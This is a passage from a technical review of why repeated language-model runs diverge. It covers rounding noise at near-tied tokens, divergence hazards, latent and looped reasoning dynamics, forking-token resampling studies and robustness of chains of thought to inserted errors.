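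Coarser arithmetic should flip choices between words whose scores are further apart. To test this, the team ran only TinyLlama's final scoring step in an 8-bit format. The share of outputs that diverged rose from 59% to 70%, and the median margin where runs diverged rose from zero to 0.0625. But when the whole model ran in 8 bits, 90% of outputs diverged and the repair gained only 1 point. Errors from earlier in the network then outweighed errors in the final step, so near-ties at that step are the main explanation only when the noise is fairly small.

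Compressing a model's weights is another source of error. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared real compression errors with random noise that changed the token probabilities by the same overall amount. The random noise caused a median of 14% more decision flips, so real compression errors don't seem especially likely to swap the top two tokens.

### Why longer runs part more often without any growth

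Even if the noise never grows, a longer run encounters more near-ties. Suppose that two runs with identical text so far have a small chance h of choosing different words at each new token. Statisticians call this chance a hazard. The share of pairs still identical then follows the same formula as the share of runs without a mistake on the compounding view:

share still identical after n tokens = (1 − h)^n ≈ e^(−hn)

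The approximation is accurate when h is small. If h is 0.7%, about half of pairs have diverged after 100 tokens and 99.9% after 1,000.

Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, provide data to check this against from speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. With exact arithmetic and greedy decoding, this gives the same text as writing one token at a time. On a GPU, the larger pass can add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. They compared the two methods using a small Qwen3 model in BF16 on 150 prompts, generating up to 128 tokens for each. Repeating the one-token method on 60 prompts gave identical outputs, but speculative decoding changed 60% of the 150 outputs.

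If 40% of pairs are still identical after 128 tokens, a constant hazard h would be −ln(0.4)/128, or about 0.72% per token. The share still identical after 64 tokens should then be the square root of 0.4, or 63%, so 37% should have parted. The observed figure was 32%, which implies a hazard of about 0.6% per token in the first half and 0.8% in the second. With 150 prompts, this difference could easily be chance. If the noise had grown by 5% per token, it would have increased more than twentyfold over 64 tokens, and the hazard should have increased by about as much, since a larger disturbance can flip proportionally more near-ties.

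The researchers also changed the calculation by padding prompts with empty tokens and by processing four prompts together. Their figures for the median first divergence step make it possible to estimate the hazard before and after that point:

| Method | Outputs changed | Median first divergence step | Hazard before it | Hazard after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | 60% | 62 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
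| Padding | 68% | 34 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Four prompts together | 69% | 44 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The hazard rose with one method, fell with another and hardly changed with the third, so there is no consistent sign of growth.

A more direct test gave both methods the same text and recorded where rounding changed the top token. The margin between the top two tokens predicted these flips with a score of 0.99, while position scored 0.45, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All 296 first divergences across the three methods occurred at margins of 0.375 or less, though only 11% of positions have margins that small.

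The cache contributed to the noise here too. On a measure of how far rounding can lift a rival token above the leading one, noise from the cache averaged 0.117 and noise from the current pass 0.078. Together they averaged 0.120, less than their sum. Khan and Kumar R also tried rebuilding the cache with one-token passes whenever a margin was small. Rebuilding the last 16 entries reduced the share of changed outputs from 58% to 32%, and rebuilding all the generated entries reduced it to zero. Rounding errors therefore persist in the cache and older entries still matter, though over 128 tokens the errors don't appear to make later flips more likely.

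The chance that two runs part depends heavily on the text. Speculative decoding changed 41% of outputs on school mathematics problems but 81% on the easier of two sets of science questions. The science answers contained nearly twice as many positions with a margin of 0.25 or less.

Du's counts for TinyLlama imply that, in the mathematics outputs, the chance that two still-matching runs would part fell from about 1.1% per token over the first ten tokens after the opening one to 0.5% per token between tokens 51 and 100. This fall is expected if some prompts lead to more near-ties than others, because pairs of runs on those prompts tend to part first, so the pairs that remain are more stable.

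A constant hazard also fails across tasks. Du and colleagues gave TinyLlama 50 problems from MATH-500, on which it wrote about 600 tokens on average, compared with about 170 on the easier problems. On MATH-500, 44% of outputs stayed identical, slightly more than the 41% on the easier problems and far more than the roughly 4% expected under the same hazard. The researchers conclude that divergence does not increase with length alone. Such a weak model may often repeat itself on hard problems, leaving few near-ties, but they didn't test this. The formula therefore explains why the chance of divergence accumulates within a run, but it does not imply that a task with longer answers must produce more divergence.

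### Changing the size of the rounding errors

The experiments with different number formats test this over much longer runs. FP16 rounds eight times more finely than BF16, and FP32 rounds 8,192 times more finely than FP16. As with the smaller disturbances discussed earlier, cutting the noise eightfold should delay the first flip about eightfold if the noise stays constant, but only by a fixed number of tokens if it grows exponentially.

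Yuan and colleagues report where the 12 configurations first gave different tokens. On the tests where runs eventually diverged on every question in both 16-bit formats, runs of each of the two reasoning models diverged on average five to ten times later in FP16 than in BF16. This is close to what constant noise would produce, but exponential growth at a suitable rate could produce the same delays.

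FP32 results better distinguish gradual divergence from a split at one near-tied word. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's runs diverged at token 46 on average in BF16 and at token 430 in FP16, whose rounding errors are 8 times smaller. If exponential growth caused this delay of 384 tokens, the growth rate would be ln(8)/384, or about 0.0054 per token. FP32's rounding errors are 8,192 times smaller than FP16's, which would add only about 1,700 tokens at that rate, so the FP32 runs should have diverged by around token 2,100. The model's AIME answers often ran far beyond that, yet its FP32 runs didn't diverge on any of the 30 problems. The other reasoning model's FP32 runs diverged on only two, at token 13,520 on average.

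Steady exponential growth therefore doesn't fit these results, and constant noise doesn't fit them perfectly either. With constant noise, well under 1% of FP32 outputs should diverge, even over 10,000 tokens. For the reasoning models, about 6% diverged on MATH-500 and 24% to 30% on the hardest programming questions. Differences might grow slowly in some runs, or part of the software might round more coarsely than FP32 does, but the experiments don't show which.

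### Reasoning models and final answers

Du and colleagues report that reasoning models gave identical outputs 10 to 15 percentage points less often than ordinary models of the same size, and had 1.7 times as many steps with a margin below the threshold. They suggest that chains of thought contain more uncertain intermediate steps, which is plausible. But the ordinary models were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the team reports elsewhere that neither gave identical outputs on any mathematics prompt. The reasoning models could not have had a lower rate than zero, so the comparison must have used different prompts or settings.

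Even with the same noise, a chain of thought with 1.7 times as many near-ties per token would have about 1.7 times the chance of diverging at each token. Writing more tokens would further raise the total chance of divergence.

Runs that produce different text often reach the same outcome. TinyLlama produced identical text on 41% of mathematics problems but the same final number on 58%. On a programming test, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical code only 26% of the time, but its programs passed or failed alike on 97.6% of problems. On mathematics, however, the same model solved 19 of 100 problems in only one of the two formats, BF16 or FP16, even though its overall accuracy was almost the same in both, at 27% and 28% respectively. With Llama-3.2-3B and the prompt format it was trained for, only 2% of problems changed between right and wrong.

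Khan and Kumar R found even fewer changes on multiple-choice science questions. Among 192 pairs of differing outputs in which both outputs named an option, the option changed only twice. Woo and Kim found that switching between the 16-token and 32-token programs changed 55 of 120 answers from Qwen3-4B but lost only one correct answer. These experiments had thinking switched off, so they do not show how often a changed word matters in a long chain of thought.

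### Why rounding cannot explain error-incoherence

Most of these experiments used greedy decoding, but random sampling makes runs diverge much faster. In Khan and Kumar R's small Qwen model, half of all positions had a top-two margin below 3.12. At a margin of 3.12 and temperature 1, the second choice has about 4% of the probability, so two independent samples differ about 8% of the time, and more often at smaller margins. Averaged over all positions, the chance of diverging is therefore at least 4% per token, and half of pairs should diverge within about 17 tokens. With rounding alone, the chance is 0.72% per token, and it would take almost 100 tokens for half of pairs to diverge.

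At a near-tie, a tiny change in the scores can make greedy decoding choose a different word, but under sampling it only shifts the probabilities slightly. If rounding changes the probabilities of two words from 50.1% and 49.9% to 49.9% and 50.1%, greedy decoding switches words, but two independently sampled runs would have differed about half the time anyway. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how rounding changes token probabilities and presented this as a first step towards understanding how rounding affects sampled text.

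Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7, comparing accuracy averaged over many runs across six configurations. With 64 runs per AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average varied by 0.37 percentage points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, whereas rounding would make BF16 vary more. Random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points with this many runs and problems. On MATH-500, the averages did vary more in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models, but never by more than 0.6 points. Similarly, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that programs varied at temperature zero, but more so at temperature 1.

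The runs in *The Hot Mess of AI* already differed in their random draws and often in their prompts, so rounding would have added very little variation. The greedy experiments show that longer runs can part more often even when no disturbance grows, but they don't explain why errors become less consistent in sampled runs.

Sampling is another problem for explanations based only on when runs first part. If two runs have a 4% chance of parting at each token, fewer than one pair in 50 would still be identical after 100 tokens. Nearly all pairs would therefore part early, whether the chain of thought is 2,000 tokens long or 8,000. If errors are less consistent in the longer chain, the cause must lie in the question or in what the runs do after they part.

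## Reasoning that feeds the hidden state back without words

In ordinary generation, a model chooses a word between one step and the next. This choice hides some small disturbances, but when two words are nearly tied, a small disturbance can change which one is chosen. Some experimental models skip the choice for part of their reasoning and feed a hidden vector directly back in as input. These models are literally iterated maps, so researchers can use them to study how the dynamics change when no word is chosen between steps.

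### Two ways to feed a vector back

Latent chain of thought replaces written reasoning with a few vectors. At each step, the model uses the hidden state from its last layer as the next input, in place of a word's vector. COCONUT teaches this in stages, gradually replacing written steps with vectors. CODI trains in a single stage, in which a model that reasons in vectors learns to match the hidden state that written reasoning produces at the answer. The model still keeps keys and values for each latent vector, so its state grows as before, but the words of the prefix no longer determine that state.

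Looped models apply the same block of layers several times before choosing each word. The hidden state therefore changes by the same rule on every pass, whereas in an ordinary transformer the rule differs from layer to layer. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers turn the result into scores for the next word. With 32 passes through the block, the model applies 132 layers in total. The block starts from random vectors and receives the encoded text again on every pass. Ouro, another looped model, passes through all 24 of its layers four times and receives the text only at the start. Both models still write ordinary words, so they reason without words only while computing a single token.

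### What the step-size ratio measures

Duraipandian and colleagues studied COCONUT and CODI on 8,792 school mathematics problems. Both models were versions of GPT-2-small and took six latent steps. The team describes CODI as a "stable attractor" and COCONUT as an "unstable expanding system", partly from pictures of the trajectories and partly from what they call Lyapunov sensitivity:

sensitivity at step t = log(|z_{t+1} − z_t| / |z_t − z_{t−1}|)

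Here z_t is the latent vector at step t. The value was negative throughout for CODI, while COCONUT had one sharp positive spike, at the third step. But COCONUT had moved unusually little between its second and third vectors. Dividing by that small distance would produce a spike even if the next move were of ordinary length.

The ratio shows whether one run is speeding up or slowing down, whereas a Lyapunov exponent describes whether two runs separate. Two small systems show how badly the measures can disagree over five steps:

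| Rule | Step sizes | Average sensitivity | A tiny gap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → 4x(1−x), from 0.2 | 0.44, 0.28, 0.63, 0.53, 0.24 | −0.16 | grows about 39-fold |
| x → 0.5x + u, from 0, with u = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 1.5, 2.75, 5.38, 10.69 | +0.59 | shrinks 32-fold |

The chaotic rule looks contracting because its last step happens to be shorter than its first. Averaging the sensitivities cancels everything except the first and last step sizes, so the average tends towards zero over a long chaotic run. The contracting rule looks expanding because its input u keeps growing and every run follows it. In a latent chain, attention to the prompt and to earlier vectors acts as a changing input of this kind.

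The ratio is somewhat related to separation. If z_t were the complete state, each step would equal the gap between the run and a copy of itself one step behind. But that gap is large, lies in only one direction, and leaves out the cache.

The team's noise test is better suited to the question. They added random noise to the prompt's vectors, ran the model again, and measured the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed latent vectors, divided by the length of the undisturbed one. Their curves are for models also trained with SIM-CoT, which ties each latent vector to a written step. SIM-CoT also removes COCONUT's spike, so the test doesn't check the one case in which COCONUT supposedly expands.

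COCONUT's relative distance was larger than CODI's at all three noise levels, but the team attributes this to COCONUT's shorter vectors. For example, a displacement of 1 is 10% of a vector of length 10 but 2% of one of length 50. At the two lower noise levels, both models' latent vectors moved further on problems they got wrong. This pattern fits the ordinary-uncertainty view at least as well as it fits a difference between two types of dynamics.

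### How noise affects written and latent reasoning

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compared the two forms of reasoning using GPT-2 with either a written chain or six COCONUT steps. As they added more noise, the written chain's accuracy on school mathematics stayed flat at first, which they attribute to the top-two margin, and then dropped sharply. COCONUT's accuracy began to fall immediately.

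They also derive a formula for how errors accumulate in a latent chain. Suppose each step multiplies an existing error by at most L and adds independent noise with variance σ² to each of the vector's d numbers. After M steps,

average squared error ≤ dσ² × (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

Zou and colleagues write this as an equation, but it is an upper limit because L is the largest possible stretching factor. If L is 1.5, the limit after six steps is about 103 × dσ². But if L is below 1, the noise levels off, as it can in a written chain, so a latent chain need not be unstable.

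The corresponding theorem for written chains is true by definition, since it considers only noise too small to change any word. The experiment's design also favours the written chain. Noise in the written chain entered just before the output, where it could change a word but could not persist in the cache, while noise in the latent chain entered the vectors that the model feeds back.

Sensitivity also depends on the task. Under noise, COCONUT's accuracy held up much better on ProsQA, a logic test that requires searching among possible paths. Without noise, COCONUT scored higher than the written chain on ProsQA (97.0% against 77.5%) but lower on the school mathematics problems (34.1% against 42.9%).

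In other experiments, mixing noise into COCONUT's latent vectors changed its answers little. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) collected five answers to each mathematics problem. With a mixture of 20% noise, the most common answer stayed the same on 76% of problems, and some of the other 24% would probably have changed in a fresh sample even without noise. The average number of different answers per problem rose from 1.86 without noise to 1.92 at 20% noise and 2.22 at 40%.

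This robustness may mean that the latent vectors have little influence on the answer, in which case a stable answer is poor evidence of stable reasoning. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), swapping latent vectors changed far fewer answers than swapping parts of a written chain.

Large differences in latent vectors can also leave the success rate almost unchanged even when the vectors affect what the model writes. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) tested a different latent method on programming problems. Adding strong noise left the vectors almost at right angles to the originals and greatly changed the text of the programs, but the share of programs that worked barely changed. The latent vectors seem to have influenced which solution the model wrote more than whether it found one.

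### Fixed points in looped models

Looped models allow a longer test, because an experimenter can keep repeating the block while the text stays the same. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 passes on 256 mathematics problems and tracked how far the hidden states were from their final values:

| Model | Layers in the loop | Usual passes in training | Receives the text on every pass | Result |
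|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Llama, converted to a looped model | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

In the models that settle, the hidden state approaches a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Each layer in the block approaches its own fixed point, so the hidden state repeats the same short cycle on every pass.

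In Huginn, only about 0.02% of tokens circled or drifted instead of settling, or 0.14% after a long system prompt. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its final state on 90% of the passes. The team chose these thresholds by eye and warns that the exact figures depend on them. The test could also be lenient if the hidden states are anisotropic, because states that mostly point in similar directions have high cosine similarity even before they settle.

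Receiving the text on every pass helps a model settle. A one-number version of the loop is

x → ρx + e

where e stands for the encoded text and ρ is the share of the old state that survives each pass. If ρ is 0.5, every starting value leads to 2e. If ρ is 1, the state grows by e on every pass and never settles. Geiping and colleagues designed Huginn so that its final state would depend on the text and not on the random starting vectors.

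The four models differ in many ways, so Blayney and colleagues also trained small versions of Parcae that differed only in ρ. They made at most 16 passes during training. With ρ at 1, the hidden states kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 passes, while with ρ at 0.25 both stayed steady. The standard version, introduced in *Parcae*, learns its values of ρ but keeps them below 1. It trained up to 1.25 times faster than earlier looped models.

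Similarity between successive states can't distinguish slow convergence from mild chaos. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, presented at ICML, instead computes a Lyapunov spectrum, which has one exponent for each independent direction in which trajectories can separate. Ouro was mildly chaotic, while Huginn converged in every direction. Measurements at eight points in Huginn's training showed that this convergence appeared early and lasted.

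In both models, strong stretching in some components nearly cancelled strong shrinking in others, so growth inside a single layer is again a poor guide to overall growth. Mild chaos may also have little effect over Ouro's usual four passes. If the exponent were 0.1 per pass, for example, a small gap would grow only 1.5-fold.

### Training for convergence

Ouro becomes less accurate when it makes more passes than it did in training. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by training the model so that its hidden state settles. Their method, STARS, varies the number of passes during training and penalises a large spectral radius. Near a fixed point, the spectral radius is the long-run factor by which each pass stretches or shrinks a disturbance. For the earlier rule taking (x, y)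 to (2y, 0.1x), it is about 0.45, so disturbances die out even though a single step can double them. Penalising the largest single-step factor would rule out such systems unnecessarily.

The team compared STARS with ordinary extra training on the same mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
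| Ordinary extra training | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

STARS halved the loss in accuracy when going from four passes to eight, from 17.5 points to 8.6. On a much simpler task, adding four-digit numbers, a small model trained with STARS stayed at 100% accuracy however many passes it made.

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) builds convergence into the model. An ordinary transformer makes a first guess, and a solver then searches for the fixed point of a smaller network that refines the guess. The solver stops when another pass would hardly change the result, so the number of passes varies. A model with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and 93.1% of a set of mazes. During training, the first guess moved so close to the fixed point that removing the solver afterwards did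 little harm.

If a model has settled, its final state should be able to replace the states from earlier passes. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, tested this by keeping only the keys and values from the last pass for each earlier token, instead of those from every pass. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed number of passes fell from 50.6% to 21.2% on school mathematics problems. Other models were trained with varying numbers of passes, chosen partly by how well each number worked. These stayed within 0.4 points of their usual average across several tests, with a cache a third of the size.

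Huang and colleagues also found that tokens settle at different times, and that later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. They describe the value of fixed points as contested, because some developers prefer a small, fixed number of passes and don't aim for convergence.

A model can also settle on a bad answer. Yang and colleagues found that some arrangements of normalization kept the hidden states bounded but led them to fixed points that gave wrong sums. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, had Huginn answer school mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with 256. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strict the answer matching was, so settling within a token did not replace a written chain for this model.

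### Why settling within a token does not make written chains agree

When the model doesn't choose a word between steps, the update rule alone determines whether a small gap between two runs grows or shrinks. Latent reasoning therefore loses some protection against small disturbances, but it also avoids the sudden jumps that dominate measurements of written chains.

Feeding the hidden state back also removes most of the randomness. In its standard form, COCONUT makes no random choices during its latent steps, so two runs on the same prompt produce the same vectors, apart from rounding. Any larger difference between the runs can only arise after the model starts writing. In ordinary reasoning models, sampling separates most pairs of runs within a few dozen tokens.

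Sampling still makes looped models diverge, because they choose a word after every set of passes. Even if Huginn settles fully before every word, two independent runs will soon sample different words. Their texts then differ, and each text has its own fixed point. Under x → 0.5x + e, a run with e = 1 settles at 2 and a run with e = 3 settles at 6. Both runs contract at every pass, but once they have settled, extra passes leave them 4 apart.

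Chaos within a token also doesn't imply that written chains will diverge. Two runs of Ouro on the same text start from the same state, so they compute the same scores unless rounding differs. With the same scores, greedy decoding would produce the same words even though the exponent is positive.

An experimenter could test whether settling matters by sampling many written chains from Huginn with different numbers of passes per word, all large enough that accuracy has stopped improving. Error-incoherence should fall as the number of passes rises if unsettled hidden states contribute to inconsistent errors, but should change little if the inconsistency comes from the choice of words.

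## Whether runs that part reach different answers

On multiple-choice tests, runs that part add to error-incoherence only if they reach different answers. Runs that differ only through rounding often reach the same answer in different words, and runs with larger changes can too. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers stopped a small Qwen model from attending to one apparently unimportant word in school mathematics problems. Another language model judged the reasoning to be substantively different in only 29% of the new responses, and 23% of the new responses gave a different answer.

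### Restarting a run from every position

To find the partings that do change answers, researchers restart one run many times:

1. Generate a base run and save its tokens.
2. Cut the run at some position and keep everything before the cut.
3. Let the model continue from the cut many times, with new random draws, and record each final answer.
4. Repeat this at every token or every sentence.
5. Plot the share of each answer against the position of the cut.

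Where the curves are flat, the words the model wrote did not change how likely each answer was. A sudden jump marks a forking point, where one choice of words made some answer much more or less likely.

For example, suppose a model is working out who the British head of state is and is about to write the current year. It writes "2021" with probability 60% and "2024" with probability 40%. After "2021", 90% of continuations end with Queen Elizabeth, and after "2024" none do. Before the model writes the year, 54% of continuations (0.6 × 90%) end with Queen Elizabeth. Once it writes the year, that share rises to 90% or falls to zero.

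The average of the two later values, weighted by their probabilities, is again 54%. This always holds if the base run and the restarts use the same sampling settings, and mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. If p is an answer's share at the start of the run, it follows that

average total of the squared changes in that answer's curve = p(1 − p)

Adding this up over all possible answers gives the variance in the squared-error version of error-incoherence. With two answers at 50% each, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The curves therefore show when a run settles on its answer, while the spread of answers at the first token determines how much uncertainty there is to resolve.

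Restarting a model from its own sampled text cannot change its average accuracy if the settings stay the same. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that a distilled Llama model's accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply when it restarted from the 25th or 200th token of its own output, and concludes that the model had locked into its path. The drop must instead come from a difference in the settings or in how the researchers chose the samples.

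### The forking-token hypothesis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, proposed that generated text contains single "forking tokens" that would greatly change what follows if replaced with a probable alternative. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks, using greedy decoding for the base run. At each position they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. This took about a million tokens per question.

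They then fitted a statistical model that divides a curve into straight segments separated by jumps, and counted the questions with at least one jump:

| Task | Questions with a jump | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
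| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Story writing with two possible endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| Tracking a flipped coin | 0% | 0.20 |

In one HotpotQA run, the correct actress was the most likely answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote the first name of a different actress. Nearly all continuations from that point gave the different actress as the answer. Some forks were at tokens that seem to carry no information. In one mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

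A jump doesn't always mean that a word redirected the reasoning. On the last-letter task, the curves often stayed mixed until the model wrote its answer, so the jump only marks where the answer appears. AQuA and MMLU also had many jumps near the end.

The survival column is harder to interpret. At each position, the hazard is the total probability of the tokens that would shift the distribution of answers by more than a set amount. Survival is the chance of avoiding all of them:

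survival = (1 − hazard at token 1) × (1 − hazard at token 2) × …

Bigelow and colleagues conclude from the low survival values that text is unlikely to get through sampling without a major shift. But their calculation keeps returning the run to the base text, which gives it another chance to leave each time. A real run soon leaves the base text through some harmless choice of words, and the later hazards then no longer apply. In the coin task, for example, average survival was only 0.20 even though the answer was typically certain from the start.

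The way they combined the samples may also exaggerate the jumps. They describe weighting each continuation by its own probability, but probable continuations already turn up more often in the samples. Weighting them again could let a few short texts dominate the result.

### Telling forks from sampling noise

With 30 restarts, an answer whose true share is 50% will typically come out about 9 points too high or too low, so a curve can look jagged even if the true share stays the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the jaggedness is noise, using 100 MMLU questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 200 continuations for each probable alternative (1,000 for two of the questions), at every token for Llama and every sentence for the reasoning model. The experiments used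 1.77 billion tokens.

They measured the difference between two distributions of answers, p and q, by the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

In the example about the head of state, writing "2021" moves the distribution by 0.36. A test for noise split the 1,000 samples at each position into separate groups and compared them. Differences due only to chance should shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the group size, a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.49, and the differences were within 2% of what chance would produce.

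With hundreds of restarts, most of the jaggedness disappeared. The curves became flat or slowly drifting stretches, separated by a few sharp changes that remained however many samples the team added. Some of these changes took a single token. With 30 samples, restarting every 16 tokens instead of every 4 raised the error near forks from 0.07 to 0.16, because the wider spacing missed the jump. Large forks were uncommon. There was one above 0.15 in 35 questions and one above 0.20 in 21.

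These results make it unlikely that every word in a chain of thought slightly affects the answer. But the continuations were short, at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model. This limit can itself produce a fork. In one of the reasoning model's examples, the jump came where continuations stopped reaching any answer.

### Where longer chains of thought settle

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the method to longer reasoning. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct run and one incorrect run. The runs averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens, and they restarted each run 100 times at every sentence. They then compared restarts that kept the sentence with restarts where the model wrote one with a different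 meaning.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations. A calculation can be essential to an answer and still show little effect on this measure, because the model would nearly always have done it anyway.

Many runs settle on an answer well before they end. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that several reasoning models assigned to each answer. They found that the models often moved from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Later steps left that answer's probability unchanged, and stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

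Other runs fork repeatedly. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) plots the estimated chance of success over one run of OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, on an AIME problem. The estimate moved by at least 25 percentage points at eight of up to 128 line breaks before settling at 100%. Some of these moves could be noise, because each estimate comes from only 16 restarts at that line break. If the true chance stayed at 50%, two neighbouring estimates would differ by at least 25 points about one time in five.

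Uncertainty about the next word is an unreliable guide to where runs fork. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), restarts where this uncertainty rose most gave about 1.36 times as many different answers as restarts where it rose least. But in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, choosing points by uncertainty worked about as well as choosing line breaks blindly. In the OLMo run, six of the ten points chosen by uncertainty came after the answer was already settled. When two words are nearly tied, the choice between them often affects only the wording.

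*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that changing the first words of a response, for instance to "Let" or "To", could switch distilled models between working straight through a problem and repeatedly backtracking, and that both length and accuracy changed. An early fork like this may be one reason some runs on a question are both longer and less consistent.

Some influences build up gradually instead. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model MMLU questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and collected 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put the first sentence of each chain, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose little by little as they added sentences, with no single sentence responsible. A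 search for sharp forks would miss this kind of influence. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures that have a commitment point from those where the model remains uncertain throughout.

### Whether settled answers stay settled

If answers behave like attractors, a run that has reached an answer should usually keep it when continued with new random numbers. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Researchers interrupted runs to ask for an immediate answer and found 379 points where that answer was correct. They sampled four continuations from each point.

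At 367 of these points, 98% of the continuations kept the correct answer. At the other 12, where the original run had gone on to a wrong answer, only 48% did. An earlier set of eight continuations per point gave almost the same two figures, so the 12 original runs weren't simply unlucky, and runs that have reached the same correct answer can differ widely in how likely they are to keep it.

Wrong paths can also be hard to leave. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed runs of Qwen3-4B on AIME problems, cut each run at ten equally spaced points, and restarted it 16 times from each point. In their examples, the success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The sharpness of the drop is informative because any failed run must lose its chance of success somewhere. However, the restarts had to fit within the original token limit,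 so some late ones may have failed because they ran out of tokens.

Adding "Wait", an instruction to try another way, or even the word "turtle" where the run was cut barely changed the success rate. The rate rose substantially when the same text arrived as a new message from the user. If these runs were in basins, the model could still leave them, and whether added text helped it do so depended on where the text appeared to come from.

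### Disturbing a chain of thought on purpose

When a model is restarted partway through a chain of thought, it continues with text it would plausibly write. Inserting foreign text is a larger disturbance, and tests whether the model can still return to the right answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran this test on nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved.

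They cut each correct chain of thought about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations. They generated 2.9 million chains in total. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

The models recovered from nearly everything. Most robustness scores were close to perfect, although changes at the 10% point did more damage than later ones and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was clearly the weakest. The cost in added reasoning varied much more:

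| Change | Effect on length in eight models |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | 0% to +14% |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning so far | −62% to +238% |
| Scatter random characters through the last step | +6% to +111% |
| Replace the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +53% to +665% |
| Add a wrong step | +9% to +32% |
| Add an invented mathematical fact | +11% to +66% |
| Replace the last step with the start of unrelated reasoning | +21% to +146% |

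The table omits the ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so its extra length can't come from recovering from a mistake. Including it raises the average length added by a wrong step from 16% to 58%. A correct step, the closest thing to an undisturbed control, added about 6% on average in the other eight models.

A few very long detours can also account for an increase in average run length. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed an AI agent's tools and context and found that successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, but the median hardly changed.

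Paraphrasing the reasoning was meant to preserve its meaning, but it caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, and it shortened the reasoning in seven of the nine models. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, such as "let me check". Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most of the other changes and returned to normal within about five sentences, but after a paraphrase it stayed at about 8%. The models seem to have continued in the more confident style and checked less. Lost content may also explain some of the loss of accuracy, because a judge model rated 2% to 8% of the paraphrases as not equivalent to the originals.

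Repeated mistakes did less harm than independent losses would predict. The researchers inserted up to five wrong steps into logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them:

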